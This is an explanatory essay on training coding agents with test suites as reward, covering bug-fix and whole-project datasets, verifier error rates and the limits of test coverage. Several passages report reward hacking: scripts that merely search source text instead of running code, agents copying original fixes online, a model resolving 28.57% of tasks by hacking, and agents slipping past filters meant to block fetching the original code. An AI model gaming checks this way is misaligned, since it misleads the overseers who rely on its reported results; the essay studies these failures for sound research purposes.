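# Reward signals for building whole software projects, and the limits of test-based verification

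## What is rewarded when an agent learns to write code, and who checks it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands in a terminal and checks the output, repeating these steps until it stops or runs out of time. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including every message, command and edit. Developers train these agents partly by setting them programming tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model to make high-scoring work more likely. This score is called the reward.

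The reward comes from a verifier, which is any procedure that checks the agent's output and returns a verdict. A person, a second language model or, for some kinds of software, a proof checker can do the checking. For code, the usual verifier is a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Tests take little compute to run and need no human involvement, and open-source developers have already written a huge number of them.

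This arrangement has worked well enough for repairing bugs in existing programs to become standard. People disagree about whether it also works for building a complete program from a written description. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argued that people cannot write enough tests for whole projects at the scale of training. The team proposed using an evaluator agent instead, a model with tools that reads, runs and tests the finished project and grades it.

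### How a verdict changes the model

One way to use a verdict is reinforcement learning, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes as "sample a completion, verify it, and update." In practice the model usually attempts the same task several times. The verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable.

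"Better" here usually means better than the rest of the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one bug and two pass. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the calculation, each passing attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failing attempt a push of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a good reason to filter the tasks first, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *SWE-Universe*. Before reinforcement learning, they ran the model on the tasks and dropped those that were too easy or too hard for it.

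A reward based only on the final result reinforces every step of a successful attempt. If an agent reads thirty irrelevant files and then fixes the bug, the reward reinforces the unnecessary reading along with the fix.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a simpler method. A model generates many attempts, the verifier discards the bad ones, and the same model or a different one is then trained to imitate the rest. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen coding model work through their tasks and kept an attempt only if it passed the task's tests and a further quality filter. This left 500,000 trajectories, or about 30 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a smaller model on them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, from 50.3% to over 61%. They also trained another model by reinforcement learning, with pass or fail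 as the reward, and its score on a multilingual version of the benchmark rose from roughly 32% to a peak of 42%.

*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) also reports results for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on trajectories from a set of tasks called R2E-Gym gave 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSWE, an agent whose only reinforcement-learning reward came from the test suite, reached 42.2%. These were separate projects, so the eight-point gap is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning adds. Both results show that a test suite can provide the training signal for this kind of task.

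### The verifier for a bug fix

The tasks and their tests come from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, because this training uses hundreds of thousands of tasks, too many for anyone to write the tests by hand. Developers propose a change to a project on GitHub by opening a pull request, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. Many pull requests link to an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and careful developers include tests with the fix.

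The Qwen Team turns these into training tasks with the SWE-Universe pipeline, which works like this:

1. Take a merged pull request. A language model splits it into a fix patch, which holds the changes to the program, and a test patch, which holds the changes to the tests. Pull requests without tests drop out.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the fix, inside a container with the software that the project depends on.
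3. A building agent applies the test patch and writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, that runs the relevant tests. If the existing tests are awkward to run directly, the agent can write a new one. The script's exit code is the verdict: zero for a pass, anything else for a fail.
4. Run the script on the old code, where it must fail, and then on the code with the fix patch applied, where it must pass. If either check goes wrong, the agent revises the script and tries again.

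An agent can cheat at step 4 by writing a script that only searches the source files for a line that the fix patch adds. The script will fail before the fix and pass after it, as required, without running the program. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have a language model read each script during construction and reject any that only match text. When they tried Claude Opus 4.5 as the building agent on 320 pull requests, 85.0% of its scripts told the two versions apart, but only 77.8% did so by running code.

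During training, the agent receives the issue and the old code. When it stops, `evaluation.sh` runs and the reward is 1 or 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems use only these two values because they leave less room for gaming the verifier.

The method has scaled very fast. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Fourteen months later, Chen and colleagues started from 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same fail-before, pass-after check to 45,320 Python tasks, which cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 each.

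The check shows only that the script can tell the broken version of a program from the one the human developer wrote. The agent in training will write a third version, and nobody has checked what the script does with that one.

### When the verdict is wrong

A verifier can err by accepting incorrect work (a false positive) or rejecting correct work (a false negative).

Fu and colleagues found a task whose tests seem to both reject correct code and reward incorrect code. The issue requires the program to check a full commit hash, the string that identifies one saved version of a project, but the tests pass with only its first seven characters. They class the task as unsolvable, which suggests that code that follows the issue fails. An agent that happened to use the short form would receive the reward. The Qwen Team found tests whose expected output includes the original developer's typing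 errors, so an agent that spells the words correctly fails.

In reinforcement learning, a false positive makes the wrong behaviour more likely, and a false negative makes the right behaviour less likely. In rejection sampling, a false positive adds a bad example to the training set, and the model learns to copy it. A false negative only removes a good example, which wastes the effort that went into generating it. That loss still matters if the verifier keeps rejecting the same kind of good solution, because the model is then never trained on one.

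How much error can training stand? *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and the false negative rate as the share of correct answers that do not. Say these are 20% and 10%. A correct attempt then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. Subtracting the group average cancels whatever both kinds of attempt earn alike, so what drives the learning is the gap between them:

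J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate) = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, good and bad work earn the same reward, so the reward carries no information about quality. *Rate or Fate?* models learning with an imperfect verifier and concludes that, as long as J stays above 0, errors mostly slow learning without changing its end result. Its experiments on programming tasks found the boundary at 0, as the model predicted.

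This is less reassuring for real test suites, because their mistakes aren't random. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* used artificial noise, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such studies typically flip verdicts afresh on each attempt, so the errors average out. A gap in a real suite stays the same across attempts. If the suite for one task doesn't include an empty input, code that crashes on empty input earns full reward every time, and the model can learn to repeat the error. Such gaps look common. The same paper cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

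Reward hacking is a kind of false positive in which the agent earns the reward by exploiting a gap between what the verifier checks and what people wanted. For example, an agent may find the original fix on the internet and copy it.

False negatives also make some tasks look harder than they are. The Qwen Team built a judge agent that checks whether each task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The share of defective tasks was much larger among those a model never solved in repeated attempts than among those it solved often. Removing the defective tasks improved reinforcement learning results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

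### From a patch to a whole project

All of this requires an existing program. The old code determines the programming language, the file layout, the function names and most of the behaviour, and the agent changes a small part of it. The tasks are also deliberately small. Chen and colleagues filter out pull requests that change too many files or lines.

In whole-project generation, the agent starts with an empty or nearly empty workspace and a specification, which describes what the software must do and which interfaces it must offer. Most work on the problem uses the benchmark *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025). Each of its 104 tasks gives the agent one specification, about 18,800 tokens long on average, and requires a complete, installable Python library. The agent sees no source code or tests while it works. The benchmark then scores the library with inherited tests, which are those the original library's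 developers wrote.

A single attempt takes many turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 182, and one run by another model reached 990. The best agent in the original experiments passed 40.2% of the tests on average. Newer models do much better. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3%.

That paper also describes RepoFactory, a pipeline that produced 10,159 whole-project tasks for training. For a task to be valid, its verifier must give full reward to the reference implementation, an existing program that behaves as required and that the agent never sees, and no reward to the untouched workspace. This is the same fail-before, pass-after check used for bug-fix tasks, but there the two states differ by a single patch, while the median reference implementation in RepoFactory has 4,200 lines of code in 26 source files. An agent writing that much code has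 many more chances to make a mistake, or to do something correct in an unexpected way.

The training was ordinary rejection sampling. A strong model attempted each task five times, for a total of about 50,000 attempts. Filtering out those with low rewards left 10,947 trajectories, covering only 5,577 of the tasks. Fine-tuning a much smaller model on these trajectories raised its NL2Repo-Bench score from 23.8% to 46.4%.

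The agent can organise the inside of the project as it likes, provided the code includes the names that the tests call. An otherwise correct library fails if it offers `load_file` where the tests import `read_file`. NL2Repo-Bench therefore lists the required functions, their signatures and the expected directory structure in the specification. RepoFactory checks the specification for every name that the tests import and sends the specification back for revision if one is missing. Bug fixes mostly avoid the problem because the names are already in the code.

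### A running example: a small SQL database

One of the 30 tasks in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is to build a database in C that supports SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. The agent receives a specification, starter code with the functions left blank, and 15 tests that it can run as often as it likes. Another 11 tests stay hidden. The reference implementation is about 30,000 lines long, which is small for a database but very large for a programming exercise.

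In SQL, `SELECT` picks out columns from a table, and `JOIN` matches up the rows of two tables, such as employees and the departments they work in. `GROUP BY` gathers rows that share a value, and `HAVING` keeps only the groups that meet some condition. The visible tests check these features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them, as any real user would. For example, a query to list the departments with more than ten employees might join the two tables, group the result by department and keep the groups with a count above ten. The specification already calls for such combinations, so the hidden tests add no requirements.

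An agent can build this database by writing a separate routine for each keyword, or by first translating every query into a common internal form that all the routines share. Either design can pass the visible tests. With separate routines, however, the grouping code may not account for the department column that the join has just added, and the combined query fails. A verifier that ran only the visible tests would still accept that database, which would be a false positive.

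A test that fails a correct database is just as easy to write. SQL lets a database return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. If a test compares the output line by line with that of the reference implementation, a database that returns the right rows in a different order fails, and the agent gets no reward.

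## Why might tests that suit a bug fix fail for a whole project?

A test suite can also make both of these mistakes about a bug fix. So the case against tests for whole projects needs something more: a reason why the errors get worse, or the tests get harder to obtain, as the software grows. The Qwen Team gives its reasons in one paragraph of *The Verification Horizon*. As a series of steps, the argument goes like this:

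1. The specification of a whole project describes what the software does and its external interfaces. It leaves the internal design and the layout of the files mostly open.
2. A suite that checks everything must cover every feature and every corner case (an unusual input or situation in which code tends to break). That easily takes hundreds of tests.
3. People cannot write hundreds of tests per project at the scale of training.
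4. Each implementation has corner cases of its own, and a suite that exists before the code does cannot anticipate them.

The team concludes that it is "infeasible to rely solely on human-written tests as a scalable reward signal" and proposes the evaluator agent instead. That conclusion depends on step 3, which the team never states outright.

The words "solely" and "human-written" narrow the claim, leaving room for tests combined with another check and for tests that agents write. In its introduction, the team goes further and writes that predefined test suites cannot cover such tasks. But it also recommends combining tests with quality filters, monitoring and evaluator agents. To check whether its evaluator's scores were sensible, the team compared them with the results of the original repositories' tests. It treated those results as an approximate ground truth, so it evidently trusts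 the tests a fair amount.

A test that uses only the public interface still works with the open design in step 1, because it doesn't depend on the code behind that interface. The benchmark *Zero2Repo* (2026) specifies the behaviour and interfaces and leaves the rest to the agent. A project scores 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) even lets the agent choose the programming language, since its tests run the finished program and check only effects such as its output, its exit code and the files it creates. However, an open design rules out tests that call internal functions by name, which a bug-fix suite can include.

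### How a small database comes to need hundreds of tests

We can check the claim about hundreds of tests using the SQL database. Suppose it supports 12 features: `SELECT`, `WHERE`, `JOIN`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `ORDER BY`, `LIMIT`, `DISTINCT`, `UNION`, counting and summing, queries inside other queries, and missing values. Eight tests per feature would make 96 tests in total.

Those tests would miss the error in the database whose grouping code can't access the columns that a join has added. Catching that kind of error requires tests that use features together. Twelve features form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so two tests for each pair add 132. They also form 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 groups of three, so one test for each adds 220. That brings the total to 448, still without any tests aimed at specific combinations of four.

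The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of features. Going from 12 features to 24 doubles the single-feature tests to 192, but it raises the tests for pairs from 132 to 552 and those for triples from 220 to 2,024. The total rises about sixfold, to 2,768. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this growth helps explain why agents do worse on SpecBench's hidden tests as projects get larger.

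A fix to an existing database avoids most of this. If the fix changes how `GROUP BY` treats missing values, for example, the new tests only have to check that change. The old code already handles most other combinations, and the project's existing tests can show whether the fix has broken any of them.

The figure of 448 is an illustration, and a careful tester could use far fewer tests. One query that uses six features contains 15 of the pairs and 20 of the triples, so a few dozen well-chosen queries could cover every triple. But each feature would then appear in about half of the queries. An agent that got only `GROUP BY` wrong could fail half the suite, and the score would make its database look much worse than it is. Small, separate tests measure partial success better, but a suite needs many more of them.

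Some published whole-project tasks have small test suites. SpecBench has only 26 tests for its SQL database, which is fewer than the number of pairs in this example, though some of those tests combine several features.

### Four meanings of "does not scale"

Someone who says that tests don't scale to whole projects could mean any of four things:

- nobody can write enough of them;
- running them costs too much;
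- they leave too much of the behaviour unchecked;
- they stop measuring quality once a model trains against them.

The Qwen Team's argument is about writing tests and what they cover, not the resources needed to run them. The team argues separately, in the paper's introduction, that optimisation weakens any verifier.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* is clearly right that writing all the tests by hand would be impractical. The projects in RepoFactory, the paper's pipeline, contain 2.09 million test definitions. At ten minutes each, writing them would take one person about 350,000 hours, or some 174 years of full-time work.

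But this was already true of bug fixes, and SWE-Universe dealt with it by taking most of its tests from pull requests. Complete projects on GitHub often come with tests too, and both RepoFactory and *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use them. *DeNovoSWE* is a set of 4,818 whole-project tasks built without human annotation. ProgramBench creates its tests by having an agent try out the original program and record how the program behaves.

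| Dataset | Projects | Tests per project | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | 30 | mean 59 visible and 93 hidden | designed for the benchmark |
| DeNovoSWE | 4,818 | mean 205, median 79, 90th percentile 464 | the original repositories |
| RepoFactory | 10,159 | mean about 206 | the original repositories |
| ProgramBench | 200 | median 770, minimum 224, maximum 14,645 | mostly written by an agent |

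These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The RepoFactory figure comes from scanning the source files for test definitions, and one definition can run many times with different inputs. The DeNovoSWE mean is pulled up by a few very large suites, including one with 8,903 tests. Half of its projects have 79 tests or fewer, and three quarters have 197 or fewer, so only about a quarter have "hundreds of tests". Either the other projects are simple enough to need fewer tests, or their developers stopped before testing them fully, and we can't tell which from the count.

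Still, the number of tests needed is not a barrier in itself. Thousands of projects already have suites of the size the Qwen Team had in mind, and nobody had to write them for training. But when a specification describes software that doesn't exist yet, someone has to write the tests. Coding agents may not be able to do this. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) tried six of them on specifications for 165 applications and concluded that they can implement specifications that they cannot test.

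Running the tests doesn't seem to be the bottleneck. RepoFactory's strong model made five attempts at each project, which would mean about 10.5 million test runs if every test definition ran once per attempt. At ten tests a second, one machine would need about 12 days, and the work is easy to split across many machines. Some suites are much slower, but the agent's own work also takes time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) timed a workload modelled on that of a coding agent in an isolated environment. In lightweight containers, the agent's actions and setup took most of the time. The study didn't time test suites separately, so this is only indirect evidence. The Qwen Team doesn't claim that running tests is the bottleneck, and it lists the ability to run them at scale as an advantage when it discusses bug fixes.

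### What a large suite can still miss

Coverage is a harder problem, and more tests only partly solve it. The usual measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. The test suites in *DeNovoSWE* have a high mean of 85.5%, partly because the dataset leaves out repositories at 50% or below.

However, line coverage can't show that a combination of features is untested. In the database with a separate routine for each SQL keyword, one test might run every line of the `JOIN` routine and another every line of the `GROUP BY` routine. Coverage of the two routines would then be 100%, but a query that uses both keywords could still fail.

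The DeNovoSWE figure is the share of the original developers' lines that the tests run. The team measured it on that code because no other version existed yet. The agent then writes a different program, and the same tests may run a much smaller share of its lines.

The Qwen Team's point about corner cases applies strongly here. Suppose the reference database groups rows by sorting them, while the agent's version stores groups in a table with room for 1,024. A query that produces 2,000 groups works in the first and crashes the second. The specification requires the right answer from both, so a test with 2,000 groups would be fair, but a developer testing the sorting version had no reason to write one. No reasonable number of tests is guaranteed to include the inputs that break a program written later.

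But "cannot anticipate" is too strong. Good testers routinely try very large inputs, however the code is written, and that would catch the 1,024-group limit. The team also gives no figure for how often such errors slip past a project's original tests. It shows that some will, but not whether they are common enough to make the reward unreliable.

Some gaps in a test suite have nothing to do with the agent's design. Zhao and colleagues describe a C compiler, built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, that passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. It also compiles invalid programs that it should reject, such as one with a `break` outside any loop, because the suite tests only valid programs, and adding more of those would not have revealed the problem.

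Yang and colleagues accept that no finite test suite can check all of a program's behaviour. In their scoring, failing a test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still differ from the original on an input nobody tried. An evaluator agent can also run only a limited number of checks, but it can read the finished code first and choose checks to suit that code.

### What changes when a model trains against the tests

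A test suite might leave 5% of the required behaviour unchecked. If a developer wrote the program without seeing the tests, mistakes are probably about as common in that 5% as anywhere else, so the score is a fair estimate of how well the whole program works. But a model trained on that score gets no reward for getting the unchecked part right, and it can learn to skip that part if doing so makes the rest easier.

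The Qwen Team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimisation towards an imperfect objective. The team says this of every verifier, including language models acting as judges, so it is no more an argument against using tests for whole projects than against using the alternatives. But a large program has more behaviour that tests can leave unchecked and the model can neglect, so the problem is again one of coverage.

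*ICAE-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for building projects, raises a different objection, that functional tests can't distinguish a narrowly hard-coded solution from a maintainable repository. More tests would help catch hard-coding, because a program that has stored the answers to particular inputs will fail on new ones. But no test of a program's output can measure maintainability, since two databases can return identical rows for every query even if one is easy to extend and the other is a mess. *ICAE-Bench* therefore adds an assessment by an agent.

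### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

The Qwen Team judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether people can produce the signal cheaply in the quantities training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable on varied and hostile inputs, and as the model being trained improves. Writing and running tests relates to scalability, coverage to faithfulness, and optimisation to robustness.

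According to the team, most existing verifiers meet only two of the three criteria. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program, are scalable and fairly robust but capture only "a thin layer of intent". Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

Classing unit tests as scalable here seems to conflict with the argument about whole projects, which depends on human-written tests failing to scale. The two claims can both hold if tests scale when they already exist, as with pull requests, but not when a person has to write each one for the purpose. By that reasoning, the inherited test suites in DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory should also count as scalable. The serious objection to those suites, by the team's own criteria, is that they may not be faithful.

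The "two out of three" claim summarises the team's judgement, and the paper sets no threshold for meeting a criterion. The paper's bug-fix results show that the summary is rough. Across three benchmarks, the model resolved 28.57% of tasks by hacking, which is hard to reconcile with calling the tests robust. That share fell to 0.56% after the team added a quality judge for the tasks and monitoring of the agent's behaviour, so robustness depended on these safeguards as well as on the tests.

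The criteria also overlap. The team defines robustness as the reliability of faithfulness. A gap in coverage can reduce faithfulness by leaving a requirement unchecked, and later reduce robustness by giving the model something to exploit. Closing the gap would improve both. The team describes a tension among the three criteria but doesn't prove that a verifier can't satisfy all of them.

### Rice's theorem

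The team argues that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The closest the paper comes to a proof is a footnote citing Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, as independent support.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as "returns the correct rows for every query", rather than to how its source code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

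Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always recognise a correct database would be able to do this. For any program P and input x, we could build a database that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then answers every query correctly. This database is correct if P eventually stops, but if P runs forever, it never answers anything and is incorrect. Checking whether the database is correct would therefore tell us whether P stops on x.

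So the footnote supports the team's modest claim that no automatic checker can be right about every program. But it can't explain why whole projects should be harder to verify than bug fixes, because the theorem covers a program of ten lines as much as one of 30,000. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the programs agents actually write, or a proof that one particular database is correct.

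Training only needs a verifier with a J above 0, not a perfect one, and the theorem doesn't limit how close to 1 J can get.

Real test suites also avoid Turing's problem by stopping a program after a time limit. A narrower requirement might be that the database must answer every 50-character query correctly within ten seconds, always starting from the same small table. A computer could check this by trying every possible query, but with 95 printable characters there are more than 10^98 of them, too many to ever try. The number of inputs would rule out exhaustive testing even if Rice's theorem were false.

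The theorem also applies to an evaluator agent, since a language model with tools is a program too. It gives no reason to prefer such an agent to a test suite.

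## Can the tests of existing repositories be reused as rewards?

A lot of existing software already has the hundreds of tests that a whole project needs, although *The Verification Horizon* assumes that people would have to write them. A researcher can take a well-tested open-source project, write a specification for it, delete the code and ask an agent to rebuild the project from the specification. The researcher can then use the original tests to score the new version.

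Suppose a small SQL database written in Python already has 400 tests. Reusing them as rewards requires no new tests, but someone still has to write the specification, which is most of the difficulty.

### Rebuilding 104 Python libraries

*NL2Repo-Bench* tried reusing the tests of existing repositories in December 2025, six months before the Qwen Team's paper. Its annotators looked for Python libraries with 300 to 120,000 lines of code, at least ten stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity) and some activity in the past three years. Each library also had to have its own test suite and pass every test in it.

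The annotators wrote each specification by working backwards from the code. A scanning program listed every class, function and constant outside the tests, with its name, signature and location. For each entry, an annotator described its inputs, outputs and behaviour, sometimes starting from an AI draft and checking it against the source. The specification also gives the directory layout and shows how to import each module, using the import paths in the test files.

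Without this detail, one wrong import path could make a working library fail every test. The team ran strong agents on the tasks before release to find such gaps. A senior engineer then reviewed the failed tests, separated the agents' mistakes from faults in the specification or test environment, and corrected those faults.

The best agent at release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, passed 51.8% of the tests on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those with at least 4,000. No agent passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries.

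Complete success is still rare. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 recent models on the benchmark, and each model passed every test for between 7.7% and 22.1% of the libraries.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Libraries passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (at release) | 40.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 7.7% |
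| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% | 22.1% |

Except in the top row, the two columns come from separate experiments. The averages are from *From Repositories to Training Environments*, while Ding and colleagues used a simple agent program and cut off internet access, so part of the gap may come from the set-up. The two measures would differ anyway, because a library that passes 99 of 100 tests counts as a failure in the right-hand column. In *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark of much larger libraries, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task misses partial success, while a test pass rate can overstate how much of the software works.

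### DeNovoSWE: replacing the annotators with agents

Training needs far more than 104 tasks, and writing specifications by hand is slow. DeNovoSWE (Zhao et al.) used agents to write the specifications and had 4,818 tasks by June 2026.

The team first ran each candidate project's tests on its own code. They kept a project only if it passed at least 90% of its tests and those tests ran more than half of its code. Some tests may therefore fail even on the original code, and the paper doesn't say whether the team removed them. If those tests stayed in, a perfect copy of the original could score as low as 0.9.

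The agents then write the specification in stages:

1. One agent explores the repository and writes an overview. Another divides the project into capabilities, which for the SQL database might be parsing queries, storing tables and grouping rows.
2. The pipeline runs the tests and records which functions and classes they use. Anything that a test file calls directly needs a detailed description. Code that the tests reach only indirectly gets one if it affects visible behaviour, and the specification leaves out the remaining internals.
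3. For each capability, a draft agent with access to the source code writes a chapter.
4. A critic agent looks for missing interfaces, vague descriptions and details that give too much away. A simple rule-based check also lists any required function that the chapter doesn't cover well enough.
5. A repair agent fixes the problems. The critic and repair agents take turns until the critic finds no serious fault or the allowed rounds run out.

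The agent that attempts the task must not find the original code. That code is on the internet, and it may also be on the machine because the pipeline installed it to run the tests. A clean-up script removes the source, the tests, installed copies, cached packages, compiled leftovers and the version history. While the agent works, filters block commands that would clone the repository, install the package or download its files. A language model also checks the trajectories for workarounds that the filters missed.

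To generate training data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each project three times, and three more times if none of those attempts was perfect. About 11,000 trajectories passed a filter that accepted lower scores on harder projects. The team fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on these trajectories and tested both on NL2Repo-Bench and on BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo, a set of 50 similar tasks.

| Model and training | BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo | NL2Repo-Bench |
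|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Same model, trained on bug fixes | 29.2% | 18.3% |
| Same model, trained on DeNovoSWE | 47.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 43.8% | 23.5% |
| Same model, trained on DeNovoSWE | 50.0% | 27.1% |

("Untrained" here means without this extra fine-tuning.)

Much of the rise from 5.8% to 47.2% probably came from learning basic skills for working as an agent. The older model could barely do the task, and training on ordinary bug fixes took it more than halfway to the final score. The newer model already had those skills, so its smaller gains from DeNovoSWE, 6.2 points on one benchmark and 3.6 on the other, are a better guide to what the tasks teach a competent model.

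### RepoFactory: revising the project as well as the specification

RepoFactory raised the score on NL2Repo-Bench from 23.8% to 46.4%, a larger gain than DeNovoSWE achieved with the same newer Qwen model and about as many trajectories. But RepoFactory used a different model to generate its trajectories and a different agent program for testing, so the larger gain alone doesn't show that its tasks are better.

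The pipeline selects Python projects with at least five implementation files and fewer than 40,000 lines. All of a project's tests must pass in a fresh container with no network access. The pipeline also excludes repositories that appear in established coding benchmarks, so that the model doesn't train on projects later used to evaluate it.

DeNovoSWE never changes the original code. RepoFactory does, in what *From Repositories to Training Environments* calls an Environment Evolution Loop, where a construction agent can rewrite the reference implementation, the specification and the tests. Three numbers guide the revisions:

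Q = A × C × S

A is validity. It equals 1 if the task passes RepoFactory's check on the reference implementation and the untouched workspace, and 0 if it fails, so an invalid task always has a Q of 0.

C is structural coupling, a measure of how much the parts of the program depend on one another. It equals R / N², where N is the number of functions in the reference implementation and R is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls. Each function counts as reaching itself, so C ranges from 1/N, when no function calls any other, to 1, when every function can reach every other.

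S is implementation scope, which combines the number of lines of code with D, the number of outside packages that the project directly needs when it runs:

S = log₁₀(lines) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

Suppose our Python SQL database has 4,200 lines and 200 functions, and uses four outside packages. If the average function can reach six functions, including itself, then R = 200 × 6 = 1,200, and C = 1,200 / 40,000 = 0.03. S is 3.62 + 0.70 − 2 = 2.32. If the task is valid, Q = 1 × 0.03 × 2.32, or about 0.070.

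Now suppose the construction agent adds another 4,200 lines and 200 functions, and the average function still reaches six. The project doubles in size and S rises to 2.62, but C halves to 0.015, so Q falls to 0.039, a little more than half its earlier value. To raise Q, the new code has to connect with the old. A grouping feature would do this if it called the existing parser, storage and join code.

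The loop doesn't follow Q strictly, though. Once a task is valid, the agent chooses either S or C to improve, giving priority to S if it is below 0.5 and to C if it is below 0.01. The pipeline keeps a revision if the task is still valid and the chosen number has gone up. It would therefore keep the doubled database, which raises S, even though Q falls. The loop runs for up to 12 rounds and takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task.

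Repairing invalid tasks also roughly doubled the pipeline's output in a trial on 500 repositories, from 169 valid tasks with no repairs to 347 with up to three repair steps each. Most of the increase came from the first repair.

Training raised the NL2Repo-Bench score to 46.4% with the loop and 41.3% without it, so the loop accounts for 5.1 of the 22.6 points gained. The paper doesn't state whether both versions trained on the same number of tasks. If the version with the loop had more, some of the 5.1 points may come from the larger number of tasks.

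### Are revised tests still inherited?

The paper describes RepoFactory's 2.09 million tests as inherited from the source repositories. That can't be true of all of them if an agent has been revising the suites.

If the agent adds running totals to the SQL database to increase its scope, it has to write both the code and the tests, because the original developers never built that feature. If it misunderstands how running totals should treat missing values, both may contain the same mistake. In that case, the validity check will still pass because the reference implementation passes the tests, but an agent in training that gets the totals right will lose reward.

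Q also gives the construction agent no reason to keep the tests thorough. A suite with a single test that imports the package could satisfy A, and neither C nor S checks the tests. If the reference implementation fails a difficult test, the agent can easily make the task valid by deleting that test. The paper reports no case of this, but it also doesn't report how many tests the loop added, changed or removed, so we can't tell how many of the 2.09 million tests are the developers' own.

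The version without the loop is better evidence for inherited tests because, as far as the paper describes it, the original suites are unchanged. That version still produced 17.5 of the 22.6 points.

### Which software qualifies

Only existing software with good tests can supply tasks this way. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark built from open-source repositories, warns that its selection favours actively maintained projects with mature testing, and that its findings may not carry over to private or legacy software. The same caution applies to DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory.

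RepoFactory also excludes projects that need outside services, graphical interfaces or special hardware. Parsers and small database engines qualify easily, but much of the software that people ask agents to build, such as phone apps, does not.

The projects are also fairly small. RepoFactory's projects have a median of 4,200 lines, while the libraries in NL2Repo-Pro have a median of 74,000. For those libraries, Qi and colleagues split the specification into an overview and a separate document for each feature. Neither training project shows whether an agent-written specification can stay complete for libraries of that size.

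Within these limits, existing repositories can still supply useful training tasks. RepoFactory's model scored 36.5% on NL2Repo-Bench after training on 3,000 tasks and 46.4% after 5,577, with no sign of levelling off.

### Fitting the specification to the tests

Here the specification comes after the tests and has to include whatever they check, whereas testers normally use an existing specification to decide what to check. Zhao and colleagues instructed their writing agents, "Do not make downstream models guess things that the tests rely on." The instructions list details such as exact signatures, the errors that functions raise, and the names of returned fields and configuration keys.

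*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark built from chains of coding tasks, discloses the same dependence between specifications and tests. The people who wrote and reviewed its specifications saw the hidden tests. An automated search of its 4,404 specifications found no mention of hidden tests, but a writer can use a test without mentioning it.

The distinction *Relic* (2026) makes between hiding a test and hiding a requirement is a good defence of adding every tested behaviour to the specification. If a specification requires software to read every valid JSON file (a common data format), a hidden test can fairly use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. If the specification requires support for JSON and CSV but the test uses YAML, a third format, the test checks something nobody requested. By this standard, the tests are fair if the specification covers every tested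 behaviour without revealing the actual test cases.

However, a specification written this way can also leave out what the tests don't check. DeNovoSWE decides which functions to describe by running the tests, so code that no test reaches is less likely to appear in the specification. Suppose the original database can restore its tables after a crash, but none of its 400 tests checks this. If the specification also omits crash recovery, an agent can leave it out and still earn full reward and satisfy every written requirement. The specification and the tests would then agree partly because both omit a feature that users would want.

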